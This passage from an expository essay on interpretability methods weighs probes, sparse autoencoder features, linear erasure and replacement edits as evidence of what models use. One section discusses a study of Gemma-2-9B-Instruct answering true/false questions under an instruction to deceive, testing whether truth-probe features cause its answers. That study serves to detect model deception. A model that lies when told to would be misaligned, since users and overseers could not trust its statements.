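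Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish between projecting directions out of the steering vector and projecting them out of the hidden states at every layer and position. Editing the vector tests only what the researcher adds, because a vector with no component along a direction can still cause later layers to produce a component along it. Projecting the directions out of the hidden states tests whether the effect passes through them at any later point.

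A claim that a model uses a direction must specify which output depends on it. The other vectors, built from descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk, had a clear effect on the model's questionnaire answers about risk in 31 of 40 tests, but no clear effect on its choices in the games in any of 40 tests. An effect counted as clear if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for random directions.

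### Features that move the probe and features that move the output

Even if a probe's direction as a whole affects behaviour, the parts that contribute most to the probe may not be the parts that affect behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active on any one input.

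Tiwari and colleagues studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it labeled statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely their directions matched the weights of the truth probe from *Truth is Universal* and, separately, by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

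They then subtracted three groups of features from the hidden state. Shared features ranked highly on both lists, probe-only features ranked highly only for the probe, and random features served as a control. The table shows how often the model's answer changed.

| Experiment | Shared | Probe-only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 13% to 27% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Average of five resamples | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
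| Features chosen on one half of the data, tested on the other | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

Removing probe-only features shifted the probe's score by a relative 0.24, compared with 0.05 for shared features. However, removing the shared features changed the answers more.

Part of this contrast follows from how Tiwari and colleagues chose the groups. They selected shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer, and probe-only features for their alignment with the probe. The held-out gap between 12.2% and 8.5% is also modest, and probe-only features still changed answers several times as often as random ones. Random features are a weak control here, though, because most are inactive on any given input, so subtracting them removes almost nothing. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a feature's alignment with a probe is a poor guide to its effect on the model. A selection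 that accounted for how active each feature was worked better and changed 17.6% of answers.

Removing the features made the model less likely to answer "True", but it did not restore honesty or make the answers more accurate. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way.

Comparing probe scores with behaviour across many models gives a different kind of evidence. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical links between words from the hidden states of 32 models. They then tested whether models with better probe scores more often gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Models with better hidden states in general might do well on both the probe and the grammar test, so the researchers added the score of a control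 probe for word meaning as a covariate.

For the main probe, a one-point increase in probe score was associated with a 0.133-point increase in grammatical accuracy (p = 0.117), or 0.109 points with the control included (p = 0.214). Neither coefficient is significant, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that syntax probes fail to predict grammatical performance. But the first p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30. The models' probe scores differed by roughly 15 points, so a coefficient of 0.30 would account for 4 or 5 points of accuracy, about half the spread between models. The results from 32 models don't rule out a relation that large.

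They also found that, on individual pairs of difficult sentences, whether a probe found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, matched whether the model chose the grammatical sentence only 40% to 60% of the time. This match rate is hard to interpret without the underlying success rates. If a model chooses correctly for 90% of pairs and the probe finds the link in 50%, the match rate has to lie between 40% and 60%, however closely the two are related.

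The study is good evidence against using a syntax probe's score to rank models by grammatical ability, but comparing models can't show whether any one of them uses syntax. If all 32 models represented grammatical links equally well and depended on them completely, their probe scores would not predict differences in grammatical ability. Only interventions can show what a particular model relies on.

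### Hidden states the model never produces

One objection to all these interventions is that they put the model in a state it never reaches on real text. Suppose a coordinate averages 0 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. If the groups are equally common, linear erasure sets the coordinate to 0.5, five standard deviations from both averages. The later layers were never trained on such values, so a change in the output may reflect their response to a strange input rather than the loss of information about number. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence corresponds to the erased state, because every subject noun is either singular or plural.

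One way to address this is to replace the value instead of removing it. Changing the coordinate from 0 to 1 can be read as changing the subject from "boy" to "boys", and later layers routinely handle plural values. The new value may still be an unusual match for the rest of the state if other properties normally change with number, and a strong edit can push the state well past the states that real plural sentences produce. A completeness of 1.00 does not rule out this overshoot, because the validation probe's predictions are just as confident there.

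Another reply is to keep the edit as small as possible. LEACE minimizes the average size of the edit, which limits collateral damage but doesn't guarantee that the edited state is one the model would actually produce. Small edits at every layer can also add up to serious damage, as in the Pythia models that did worse than word frequencies. Distributed alignment search instead swaps in the component from another real example, so the model has at least produced that component before.

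Checks on the output can detect a general breakdown. Tiwari and colleagues confirmed that the model still gave a valid "True" or "False" answer every time, and that removing shared features took away only 5.7% of the hidden state's length on average. A model can pass such checks and still compute its answers abnormally.

Another advantage of replacement is that it should change BERT's choices in a specific direction. If an edit only damaged BERT's representation of the subject, BERT would choose the correct singular or plural verb about half the time. AlterRep instead lowered its accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero in most settings, so BERT consistently chose the verb that matched the new number. General damage is unlikely to explain this reversal, which shows that the edit is sufficient to control the verb. Evidence that BERT normally chooses verbs this way would require an edit no larger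 than the difference between its representations of real singular and plural sentences, and removing that difference should also make its choices worse.
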